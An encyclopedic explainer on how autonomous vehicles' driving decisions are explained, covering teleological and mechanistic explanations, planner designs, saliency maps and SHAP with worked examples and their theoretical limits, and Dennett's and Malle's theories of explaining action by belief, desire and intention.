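# Teleological Explanations of Autonomous Vehicle Behaviour

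## What it means to explain a car's action by its purpose

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is steered, accelerated and braked by software. Passengers, engineers, crash investigators and regulators sometimes need to know why it acted as it did. A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) accounts for an action by the purpose or intention it serves, for example that the car slowed to avoid hitting someone. A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same action by what happened beforehand to produce it. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people, has mostly supplied mechanistic explanations. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, among others, have proposed that explanations of driving should include purposes too.

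### One stop at a crossing, explained four ways

A car approaches a corner where a building blocks the view. It slows, turns right, and stops at a crossing where two pedestrians are waiting. When they have crossed, it drives on. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed people a short animated video of this event and asked them to explain it in their own words. The researchers sort explanations into four modes.

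A descriptive answer restates what happened, for example that the car turned right, waited and drove on. This is not strictly an explanation, and the framework includes it only because people often offer descriptions as explanations. A mechanistic answer follows the pattern "x happened because y happened" and relies on a stable principle, stated or implied, by which the same conditions would produce the same result. One participant wrote that the car "was influenced by the two pedestrians waiting to cross", and added that a car must slow down for a 90-degree turn. A counterfactual answer describes what would have happened had something been different. Another participant wrote that without the pedestrians, the car could have sped up to the limit immediately. A teleological answer follows the pattern "x happened in order to bring about y" and refers to a purpose, a function, or an agent's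 goals, intentions or desires. One participant wrote that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians".

The teleological mode is deliberately broad. It covers functions as well as intentions, so a teleological explanation can cite the purpose of traffic laws (coordinating drivers, preventing accidents) even though no single agent holds that aim. Someone can therefore explain a car's stop by its purpose without deciding whether the car has anything like a wish. The modes also overlap in ordinary speech. For example, "It stopped for the pedestrians" passes as a description, but the word "for" suggests a purpose.

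### Road events and software processes

There are two kinds of mechanistic explanation for why the car braked. One cites an event on the road, such as the pedestrians at the crossing, and anyone who watched the video could give it. The other cites what happened inside the system. For example, an engineer might say that a certain group of pixels raised the activity of one layer of a neural network, which raised the braking output. Both kinds cite something that preceded the braking and helped to produce it.

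Gyevnar and colleagues use "mechanistic" in both senses. When they describe explainable AI in general, a mechanistic explanation traces how mathematical operations turn input into output. In their participants' answers and the rating questions, mechanistic content concerns other road users, road layout and traffic laws. An earlier paper from the same group, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the word only for events on the road. It presents CEMA, a program that generates verbal explanations from simulated traffic. In the opening example, a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, and CEMA answers, "To decrease the time to reach the goal", which the paper labels teleological. The passenger then asks why changing lanes was faster. CEMA answers that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating, which the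 paper labels mechanistic even though it doesn't describe the software's internal workings.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) shows the activations (the numerical outputs) of the first two layers of a network that steers from a camera image. The activations traced the outline of an unpaved road, but were mostly noise for a forest with no road. An engineer can learn from this what the network picks out of an image, but a passenger learns very little about why the car turned. Feature attribution, which scores each input's influence on the output, is the same kind of explanation. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) cautions that importance is not causation, since the scores can often change while the output stays the same.

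The two answers call for different evidence. Video footage can show that pedestrians stood at the crossing and that the car stopped, but not that the pedestrians caused the braking. Perhaps the software responds to the painted stripes and would have stopped at an empty crossing. To find out, someone has to inspect the software or rerun the scene without the pedestrians.

### Taking away the cause, taking away the action

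Running the scene again without the pedestrians is a counterfactual test, and counterfactuals also come in two forms. The usual form comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, in which "C caused E" means roughly that E would not have happened if C had not happened and other factors had played out as they did. In the crossing example, the car would not have stopped if there had been no pedestrians. This counterfactual identifies a cause of the stop but not its purpose.

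The other form of counterfactual keeps the pedestrians but removes the stop, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them". The first form is "if not C, then not E", where C is the cause (the pedestrians) and E is the action (the stop). The second is "if not E, then B", where B is a bad outcome. Only the second reveals a purpose, because it shows what the stop prevented. Participants in the 2025 study were asked to change the scenario so that the car would act differently, which invites them to remove the cause. Some removed the action instead, including one who wrote that the car "could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking".

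A car's stop can prevent a collision without that being its purpose. Suppose the motor had failed and the car had rolled to a halt just short of the crossing. The car would have hit the pedestrians had it not stopped, but nobody would conclude that it stopped in order to spare them. A car stops for that purpose only if the prospect of hitting them helped produce the stop. Gyevnar and colleagues describe teleological explanations as implicitly causal, because the car stopped after computing that driving on would have worse consequences. Whether a particular car computes such consequences depends on how engineers built it.

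### Where driving software contains a goal

Kuznietsov and colleagues divide conventional driving software into three parts. Perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and of the car's own position. Planning, together with prediction of what others will do, chooses the path and speed. Control turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake. At the crossing, perception detects two pedestrians, prediction indicates that they will step out, the planner selects a path that ends before the stripes, and control applies the brakes. If the software contains any purposes, they will mostly be in the planner.

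Some planners search over possible futures and score them. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes one such planner, IGP2. The ego vehicle (the one whose behaviour is in question) has an explicit goal, such as a target location. IGP2 simulates many sequences of manoeuvres, such as following the lane, turning, giving way and stopping, while other vehicles move along predicted paths. A simulation that ends in a collision receives a set collision reward, while one that reaches the goal receives a weighted sum of travel time, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), path curvature and safety distance to the vehicle ahead. Quantities like these are called reward components. The planner then picks the manoeuvre with the best estimated total reward.

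Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, publish their weights. Their system chooses between paths that two other planners propose, one working by rules and one a trained network. It first rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. It scores the survivors, with every component between 0 and 1:

total = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

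performance = (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 14

Because the safety scores multiply the rest, a zero on any of them makes the total zero, however quick or comfortable the path. In an invented example, two candidate paths at the crossing both stay clear of the pedestrians and have every multiplier at 1. Early braking scores 1.0 for time to collision, 0.3 for progress and 1.0 for comfort, which gives 0.75. Late braking scores 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which gives about 0.61. Early braking wins, and we can explain the choice from the scores by saying that the car gave up some progress to gain a margin of safety. We cannot explain why the trained network proposed its path, since Mosaic treats both planners as black boxes.

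Trained planners mostly learn by imitation. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that recordings of human or expert driving remain the dominant source of training signal. Training adjusts the planner until its path lies close to the one the recorded driver took, so the planner copies bad habits along with good ones. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows two such planners reproducing a recorded driver's speeding. The driver may have been in a hurry, but the planners' training target measures only closeness to what the driver did, not time saved.

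A single network can also replace the whole chain from camera to controls. Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained one on about 72 hours of driving to minimise the mean squared error between its steering command and the human driver's. They gave it no destination or rule about collisions. It controlled only the steering, so it could not have stopped for anyone. The network in Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, also outputs acceleration, again learned from human drivers. If those drivers braked for pedestrians, such a network can learn to brake when it receives similar images, even though its training data includes only the drivers' braking and not their purpose.

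A planner that ranks futures requires someone to write down what makes one future better than another. Imitation requires only examples of what a driver did, so nobody has to state a goal. Route commands are a partial exception. The same camera image can call for a left or right turn depending on the destination, so many imitation systems take a route command as an extra input. One could truthfully explain such a system's right turn at the corner by the route, but no comparable input would explain its stop at the crossing.

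Current cars mix these designs. Guan and colleagues describe trained planners that score imagined futures, and "end-to-end" systems that keep explicit objects and maps inside the network. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its own mixture in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its driving model trains in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a smaller copy of a large model runs in the car. A separate layer then checks each proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. An aim such as avoiding collisions may be explicit in both the training rewards and the checking layer, while the network that proposes the path contains only habits learned in training. An engineer who is told "It stopped to avoid the pedestrians" would want to know whether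 this refers to the rewards, the checks or the learned habits, since it could refer to any of them.

### Whether an explanation is true, pleasing or useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the system's decision. The standard contrast is with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. This contrast comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on natural language processing. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

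Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe a model's decision-making. Researchers rely on indirect measures, which can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction as its measure, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should help an observer foresee what the model will do on related inputs. An observer who hears that the car stopped for the pedestrians will expect it to drive over an empty crossing. If it stops there too, the explanation has misled the observer. This test is sensible, but an explanation by purpose can pass it without describing any computation. A network that merely imitates careful drivers may behave just as if it aimed to protect pedestrians, and "it stops to protect them" will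 then predict its behaviour well. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a decision "justifiable" if one can defend it as good without explaining how the system reached it. It is safest to read many teleological explanations of cars as justifications in this sense.

Perceived quality is how satisfying, complete and detailed people find an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues average ratings of these three qualities into one score of people's impressions, because the three rise and fall together. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system. That feeling can weaken when users are tested. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites a study in which users' rating fell after a test of what they knew.

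Such a test probes a person's mental model, the working picture of how the car behaves that they use to predict it. A passenger who expects the car to creep round blind corners will not be alarmed when it slows beside the building. Researchers agree that mental models are crucial, yet the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found few studies that examined them directly, and those relied on self-reports or interviews afterwards. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a complete record of a network's activations would be faithful but would not change a passenger's mental model.

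### How purposes entered explainable driving

Early work on explaining learned driving looked inside the network. NVIDIA's engineers published pictures of their steering network's activations, then *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), on the same system. Kim and colleagues produced explanations in sentences instead, by training a model on human-written reasons for 6,984 driving videos. Most of the reasons they quote are road events, such as a red light or a clear street. Social science was a separate influence. Gyevnar and colleagues credit Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things with popularising the idea that machine explanations should follow human habits. One such habit is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This idea could be applied to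 planners with written goals, and CEMA drew both purposes and road events from one set of simulations. AXIS, the system in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), has a language model query a simulator before it writes an explanation. One of its explanations of a lane change uses both forms of counterfactual. If the car had stayed in its lane, it would have had to slow sharply, and if the other vehicle had not merged, the car would have carried on without changing lanes.

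## How saliency maps and feature attribution explain a driving decision

Engineers who want to know why a neural network made a car brake or turn often start with feature attribution, which scores each part of the network's input by its estimated influence on the decision. If the input is a camera image, they can draw the scores over it as a saliency map.

### From a camera image to a saliency map

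Take a network that receives one image from a forward-facing camera and returns a steering command. The image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Call the list x and the command f(x). To make a gradient saliency map, engineers first run the image through the network. They then work backwards through its layers with the chain rule of calculus, which gives the rate at which the command would change if one number in the image changed slightly and the rest stayed fixed. They ignore whether the change is to the left or right, keep one value per pixel (often the largest of its three), and colour the picture accordingly. The score of input i is

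S_i = | ∂f(x) / ∂x_i |

If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 would change the command by 0.002, that pixel's score is 0.2. A single backward pass computes the scores of all pixels, so making the map takes little computation.

The score describes only very small changes. If a network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian's coat slightly brighter will change nothing, and the pedestrian's pixels will score close to zero. Integrated Gradients, a later method, tries to fix this. It starts from a baseline image b, often entirely black, and moves towards the real image in small steps, averaging the slopes along the way:

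IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Many current networks return a planned path instead of a single command, so engineers must first choose a number for the attribution to explain. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the distance between the original path and the path the planner produces when they cover part of the image.

### Dividing a braking score among its causes

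SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the network's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, usually the training data. With n inputs, the share of input i is

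φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what input i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The share is therefore the average of what the input adds, over every order in which the inputs could join.

In this invented example, a network gives a braking score from 0 to 100 for a scene with a pedestrian, a wet road and a lead vehicle (the vehicle in front).

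| Inputs at their actual values | Braking score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Wet road | 16 |
| Lead vehicle | 28 |
| Pedestrian | 50 |
| Wet road, lead vehicle | 40 |
| Pedestrian, lead vehicle | 58 |
| Pedestrian, wet road | 68 |
| All three | 76 |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. The pedestrian adds 40 in the two orders where it comes first, 52 in the one order where it follows only the wet road, 30 in the one order where it follows only the lead vehicle, and 36 in the two orders where it comes last.

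pedestrian = (2 × 40 + 52 + 30 + 2 × 36) / 6 = 39

wet road = (2 × 6 + 18 + 12 + 2 × 18) / 6 = 13

lead vehicle = (2 × 18 + 8 + 24 + 2 × 8) / 6 = 14

The shares add up to 66, the difference between the full score of 76 and the baseline of 10. This property, called completeness, is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it leaves none of the braking unaccounted for. However, the shares don't show how the inputs combine. The wet road's share is 13, but it adds only 6 by itself and 18 when the pedestrian is there. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 8 for three inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so software samples the combinations and, for images, blanks out groups of pixels together.

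### How these methods entered driving research

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* describes the first well-known saliency maps for a steering network, NVIDIA's PilotNet. The engineers computed them from the network's activations, without gradients or Shapley values. They averaged the activations in each layer into a single map. They then enlarged the top layer's map to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result down to the camera image. Regions active at every level stayed bright. The maps highlighted lane lines, the bases of cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road. In one image, they did not highlight a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. This makes sense for a network that only steers, but a network that also brakes should respond to a crossing.

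The engineers then tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. They shifted those regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, and left the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, this changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole picture did, while shifting only the background changed it much less. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together have the most influence on the steering, but it does not show that each highlighted object matters, because they all moved at once. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied the same mapping method to another steering network, and its maps highlighted the silhouette of a valley as well as lane markings and nearby vehicles.

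Kim and Canny (2017) tested the highlighted regions one at a time in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network has an attention stage that divides the image into a grid of 200 cells and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Later layers receive each cell's features multiplied by its weight, so the attention map is part of the computation. But a cell with a high weight doesn't necessarily affect the steering, because the attention stage has to pass on anything that might matter, including trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

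Kim and Canny therefore added a step they call causal filtering. They grouped the high-weight areas into blobs, blanked out each blob in the image, ran the network again, and kept only the blobs whose removal affected the prediction. On two sets of driving recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. The filter has a weakness, since the network would rarely see a blank patch on a road, and the patch itself might change the steering. Adding attention had little effect on accuracy. On one set of recordings, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 without it.

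*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network, produced vague maps that did not make the model easier to interpret. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), gradient maps were popular in other fields but had no notable use in end-to-end driving at the time.

By September 2023, when Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the literature, attribution had become the most common way to explain driving software. The largest group of their 84 papers (35) covers methods that produce an explanation as a by-product of running the system, and 30 of those explain by scoring the importance of inputs. Heat maps were prominent for perception, and attention was the usual choice for planning and prediction. SHAP appeared mainly where researchers had trained a simpler model to approximate a complicated one.

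Researchers still use these methods in 2026, but *TuringPAI* (2026) notes that attribution maps have been used less to evaluate newer vision-language-action models, which combine camera images and language to produce driving actions. It uses Integrated Gradients to attribute the planned path to input from seven cameras, then compares the maps from two versions of its model by eye. In one scene, the more efficient version's map also highlights a vulnerable road user (such as a pedestrian or cyclist) at the front left. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue.

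### Finding wrong cues and unused cameras

Attribution is most useful to engineers when it reveals that a network depends on something it shouldn't, or ignores something it should use. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a network for locating bus chargers. Its developers used heat maps to find spurious detections and then to create more training data, which made the network more robust. Another team removed points from laser-scanner data and recorded how a 3D object detector's output changed, to help developers spot faulty behaviour. A third team built a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that compares each new saliency map with a stored one for that type of sign. If the network reports a stop sign but the map highlights the tree behind it, the monitor can raise an alarm.

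In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found a planner that did not use its rear-facing camera. They found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction to that camera, and removing its images did not change the internal features they were tracking. The finding is convincing because two different tests agree. Engineers can also act on it easily, either by removing the camera or by changing the training so that the planner has to use it.

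Yang and colleagues tested whether attribution maps can be used to detect bad plans. They studied three planners on recorded drives with six cameras and measured how concentrated each map was, reasoning that a planner is fragile if it relies on one small region or a single camera. From these measurements, they predicted whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle. These predictions had an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64, and the maps did about as well on scenes the researchers had held back. The maps therefore carry information about the planner, but this does not show that any particular map gives the right reason for a particular path. The method is far too slow to use while driving, since one map took about three minutes for the fastest planner and 21 for the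 slowest.

Saliency maps are less suited to explaining decisions that depend on something being absent. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that one planner gives its top score for obeying traffic lights when there is no traffic light in the scene. Similarly, a car drives over an empty crossing partly because nobody is there, but a saliency map has no pedestrian to highlight.

### What an attribution score cannot guarantee

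The most general objection is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider any method that is complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linear means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Now suppose an engineer sees only the scores and has to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near the current input, for example that braking rises as a pedestrian comes closer, or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the engineer correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, taking the worst case over all models that fit. The theorem says that for any rule the engineer might use,

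specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already achieves equality, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, and neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. For example, two networks might set braking by the distance to a pedestrian. Both return 60 at 20 metres and average 30 over the training data, so both give the distance a score of +30. But as the pedestrian comes closer than 20 metres, one network brakes harder and the other eases off. The score is the same for both because it does not depend on the slope at 20 metres. Even with more inputs, a flexible model can combine any behaviour near the current scene with any score, since its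 behaviour in distant scenes can make up the difference.

The researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. Gradients have a guarantee for sufficiently small changes, but removing a pedestrian from a crossing is too large a change for it to cover.

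Other critics object specifically to Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match their proposed uses, and recommends them only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact values can give weight to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

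In an invented example, a car brakes if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and each is present half the time, independently. Suppose there is a pedestrian and the light is green. The pedestrian alone guarantees braking, so the green light is irrelevant by this definition. Yet the green light has a Shapley value of −0.125, compared with +0.375 for the pedestrian. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because Shapley values count every combination of inputs, including some that should be excluded.

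Correlated inputs are a further problem for feature attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank the same inputs differently. Driving data contains many correlated inputs. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard found that a planner's score for obeying traffic lights depended partly on whether a vehicle was close in front, presumably because vehicles often queue at lights.

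### How much of the case for attribution survives

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. The green light's negative score is reasonable as a measure of how that fact moved the chance of braking away from its average, since a green light does make braking less likely. The score is misleading only if it is read as showing which facts were enough to make the car brake. Critics and defenders of SHAP partly disagree about what "important" means, and readers need to know which meaning applies to a score.

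The impossibility theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so it doesn't prove that the scores for a particular planner are uninformative. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Their image experiments scored single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, while a driving engineer is more likely to score a whole pedestrian or a whole camera. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that scores for larger regions contain usable information. Still, a defender of SHAP can't assume that its scores are informative for a given network, because the near-random results came from ordinary trained networks.

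The best defence of these methods is that engineers needn't rely on the scores alone. They can use a map to pick out a part of the input that may matter, change it and run the network again, as NVIDIA's engineers did by shifting pixels and Kim and Canny did by blanking out blobs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs like these and prove that enough of them will give the right answer. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. A company has time for this when investigating a fault, but a car cannot do it between seeing a pedestrian and braking. Kuznietsov and colleagues similarly conclude that these methods are useful for building explanations but not sufficient for regulators or courts.

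Much less evidence exists on how saliency maps affect the people who look at them. Kuznietsov and colleagues list no user studies for the 35 papers in their largest group, though they describe one human evaluation from one of those papers. In it, people found explanations that highlight whole objects more persuasive than ones that highlight pixels, and adding text increased trust. But the paper's explanations did not necessarily match the system's decisions, so greater trust was not clearly an improvement.

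### The same input can serve different ends

Even if every attribution score were faithful, the scores would not show what an action was for. A driverless taxi might slow down beside a person at the kerb to avoid hitting them because they are about to step into the road, or to pick them up because they are the next passenger. The person's pixels could have the highest score in both cases, with identical maps. If the pick-up request is also an input, it will receive a score in the second case, which is a strong clue to the purpose. But that score only measures how much the request contributed to the braking, and the reader works out the purpose by knowing what a pick-up request is.

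Conversely, different inputs can serve the same goal. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to drive home but takes another route because the usual one is closed. If a car did this, attribution would highlight different junctions, signs and lanes on the two routes, but the scores would not show that both trips had the same goal.

Attribution can come closer to identifying a purpose when the planner has a separate output for each aim. Motzkus and Bernhard examined a planner that scores each candidate path separately on criteria including progress, collisions, lane keeping and traffic lights. Using a method that explains decisions through learned concepts instead of pixels, they found internal features that respond to a vehicle ahead and influence every score. A vehicle ahead limits how far the car can go, is something it could hit, and shows where the lane runs. A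 single importance score for that vehicle would merge these roles. The researchers could separate them only because the planner's designers had given each aim its own labelled output.

They then looked at paths the planner had not chosen. On forward paths likely to hit the vehicle ahead, the same features influenced the collision scores much more strongly than on the chosen path. An attribution map of the chosen path alone therefore shows little of the danger that path avoided.

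## The philosophy and psychology of explaining action by belief, desire and intention

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice that philosophers and psychologists call folk psychology. Explaining a self-driving car's behaviour by its purposes extends this practice to a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have purposes of its own. Psychologists have studied why explanations by purpose come so naturally to people, and when these explanations help them predict what happens next.

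### Three ways to predict a braking car

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, or stances, for predicting a chess computer's moves. All three also work for predicting what a car will do as it approaches a crossing.

In the physical stance, people predict what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. If rain halves the braking force, it needs 25 metres. In practice, nobody could predict the car's decision to brake this way, because they would have to trace electrical signals through billions of transistors. But people can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. Worn brake pads, for example, will lengthen the stopping distance whatever the software commands.

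The design stance predicts behaviour from what each part is designed to do, assuming that each part does it. Suppose an engineer knows that the perception software detects pedestrians up to 60 metres away and that the planner rejects any path passing within a metre of one. She can predict, without doing any physics, that the car will brake for a pedestrian in its path, though she will be wrong if the camera is broken. Dennett points out that the notion of a function is already teleological. Explanations that cite what the planner is for therefore belong to the design stance and do not ascribe any wish to the car.

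Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores a system's design and assumes that it will do whatever is most rational, given its goals, constraints and information. For example, the car has to reach its destination, must not hit anyone, and has detected a woman stepping off the kerb, so it will stop. The information can be wrong, so if low sun has blinded the camera, the same reasoning predicts that the car will drive on. However, these predictions rely on the design being a good one. If the software checks for pedestrians only at marked crossings, a woman who steps out elsewhere and expects the car to stop will be wrong, and she could not have foreseen this from the intentional stance.

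Dennett thought the intentional stance was worth adopting when a system is probably well designed but too complicated to predict in other ways. By 1971, the designers of the best chess programs could no longer predict the programs' moves from the design. He thought the choice of stance was practical and depended on a person's role. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. With a car, these roles might fall to a pedestrian, a software engineer and a mechanic.

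### What a belief, a desire and an intention each contribute

A desire is for an outcome that the agent is trying to bring about. A belief is about how things stand or what an action would lead to. An intention is the plan that the agent has settled on. Planners that score possible futures, such as IGP2, have rough counterparts of all three.

| State | Nearest counterpart in such a planner | Example |
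|---|---|---|
| Belief | Detected objects and their predicted paths | "It stopped because two people were about to cross" |
| Desire | Reward components | "It stopped to avoid hitting anyone" |
| Intention | The chosen path | "It is slowing because it is going to turn right" |

Each of these examples mentions only one state, because the listener can usually supply the rest. Someone who hears that two people were about to cross will assume that the car had to avoid hitting them, and someone who hears that it stopped to avoid hitting anyone will assume that somebody was in the way. An explanation that leaves out a state fails when the listener would guess that state wrongly. On an empty street, "to avoid hitting a pedestrian" is baffling, while "it mistook a plastic bag for a pedestrian" is enough to explain the stop. If a driverless taxi slows beside someone who might be either a hazard or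 its next passenger, the explanation has to state the goal.

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* describes a passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car has taken an unfamiliar turn. The passenger presumably knows the destination, so "the bridge is closed" would probably be a better answer than "to get you home". In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (1997) argues that observers can infer a person's desires from an action fairly easily, but that beliefs concern details of the decision, such as which alternatives the person considered, that may be known only to that person. If the same holds for cars, passengers will often guess the purpose unaided but need to be told what the car detected or predicted.

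A car's software holds too many "beliefs" to list, so an explanation must select a few. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied how people choose which beliefs to mention. They showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for keys, then asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural they seemed. When the player walks to box 1, "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" seems a better explanation than "The player believes that box 2 is empty", even if the second is almost certainly true.

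The researchers scored each belief's causal relevance from three probabilities. Necessity is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief. Sufficiency is the probability that the player would have acted the same way with it. Normality, N, is how likely the belief was beforehand. Leaving out two exponents that the researchers fitted to the data, the score is

relevance = (1 − N) × necessity × N × sufficiency

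This measure could be applied to a car that stops at a crossing. The car was certain to "believe" that it was on a road, so the normality of that belief, N, is 1 and its relevance is 0. Suppose its belief that a woman was about to step out had a normality of 0.3, a necessity of 0.9 and a sufficiency of 0.8. The relevance is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.15. In the experiment, causal relevance scores correlated at 0.81 with people's average rankings, compared with 0.36 for the probability that the statement was true. The participants already knew the player's goal, so the result concerns only how people choose among beliefs.

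### Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour

According to Malle, people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. He and Joshua Knobe found that people call an action intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed that the action would lead to it, formed an intention to act, had the skill to do it and was aware of doing it. Someone who tosses a penny wanting heads, and gets heads, has not made it land that way intentionally unless they have learned how to.

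If people judge a behaviour unintentional, they explain it by plain causes, as in "the car skidded because the road was icy". If they judge it intentional, they have three options in the later versions of Malle's theory:

- Reasons are the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent acted: "It braked so as not to hit the dog."
- The causal history of reasons is whatever gave the agent those reasons: "It braked because its makers trained it on cautious drivers."
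- Enabling factors are what allowed the action to succeed: "It stopped in time because it has good brakes."

To test the first step, Malle asked one group of students to rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group to explain them. The first group's ratings closely predicted whether the second group would give causes or reasons (r = 0.93). Causal histories made up only 10% of the explanations of intentional behaviour. He then reversed the experiment by giving people explanations of ambiguous behaviours, such as "Anne drove above the speed limit". People judged the speeding intentional when they read a reason for it, and unintentional when they read a cause. If people respond similarly to cars, a company may make speeding seem deliberate by saying "it was keeping up with traffic", or accidental by saying "the map had an old speed limit". This could affect whom people hold responsible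 for a crash.

Malle also showed that people often leave out the words that mark a reason as a mental state. They might say that Ann waters her plants "because they'll grow faster", meaning that she thinks they will. Similarly, "the car stopped because two people were about to cross" may be short for "because it detected that they were about to cross". The Edinburgh researchers would class this sentence as mechanistic because it cites an event on the road, but Malle would class it as a reason if the speaker regards the stop as intentional. Each classification suits its own purpose, but a count of mechanistic answers in a study like theirs cannot show how often people regard the car as an agent.

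When people want to know someone's reasons, they usually ask that person, because they presume that people know why they acted. The person can then mislead them. Malle's example is a schoolboy who explains a fight with whatever reasons will best appease his teachers. Listeners guard against this by checking whether the reason fits the person, the situation and the culture. If Ann says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, Ben can object that the plants aren't dry. A passenger can likewise object if a car's explanation is "to let the bus pull out" and there is no bus. If there is a bus, the explanation is plausible even if the bus had no effect on the car's decision, and the passenger cannot tell whether it did.

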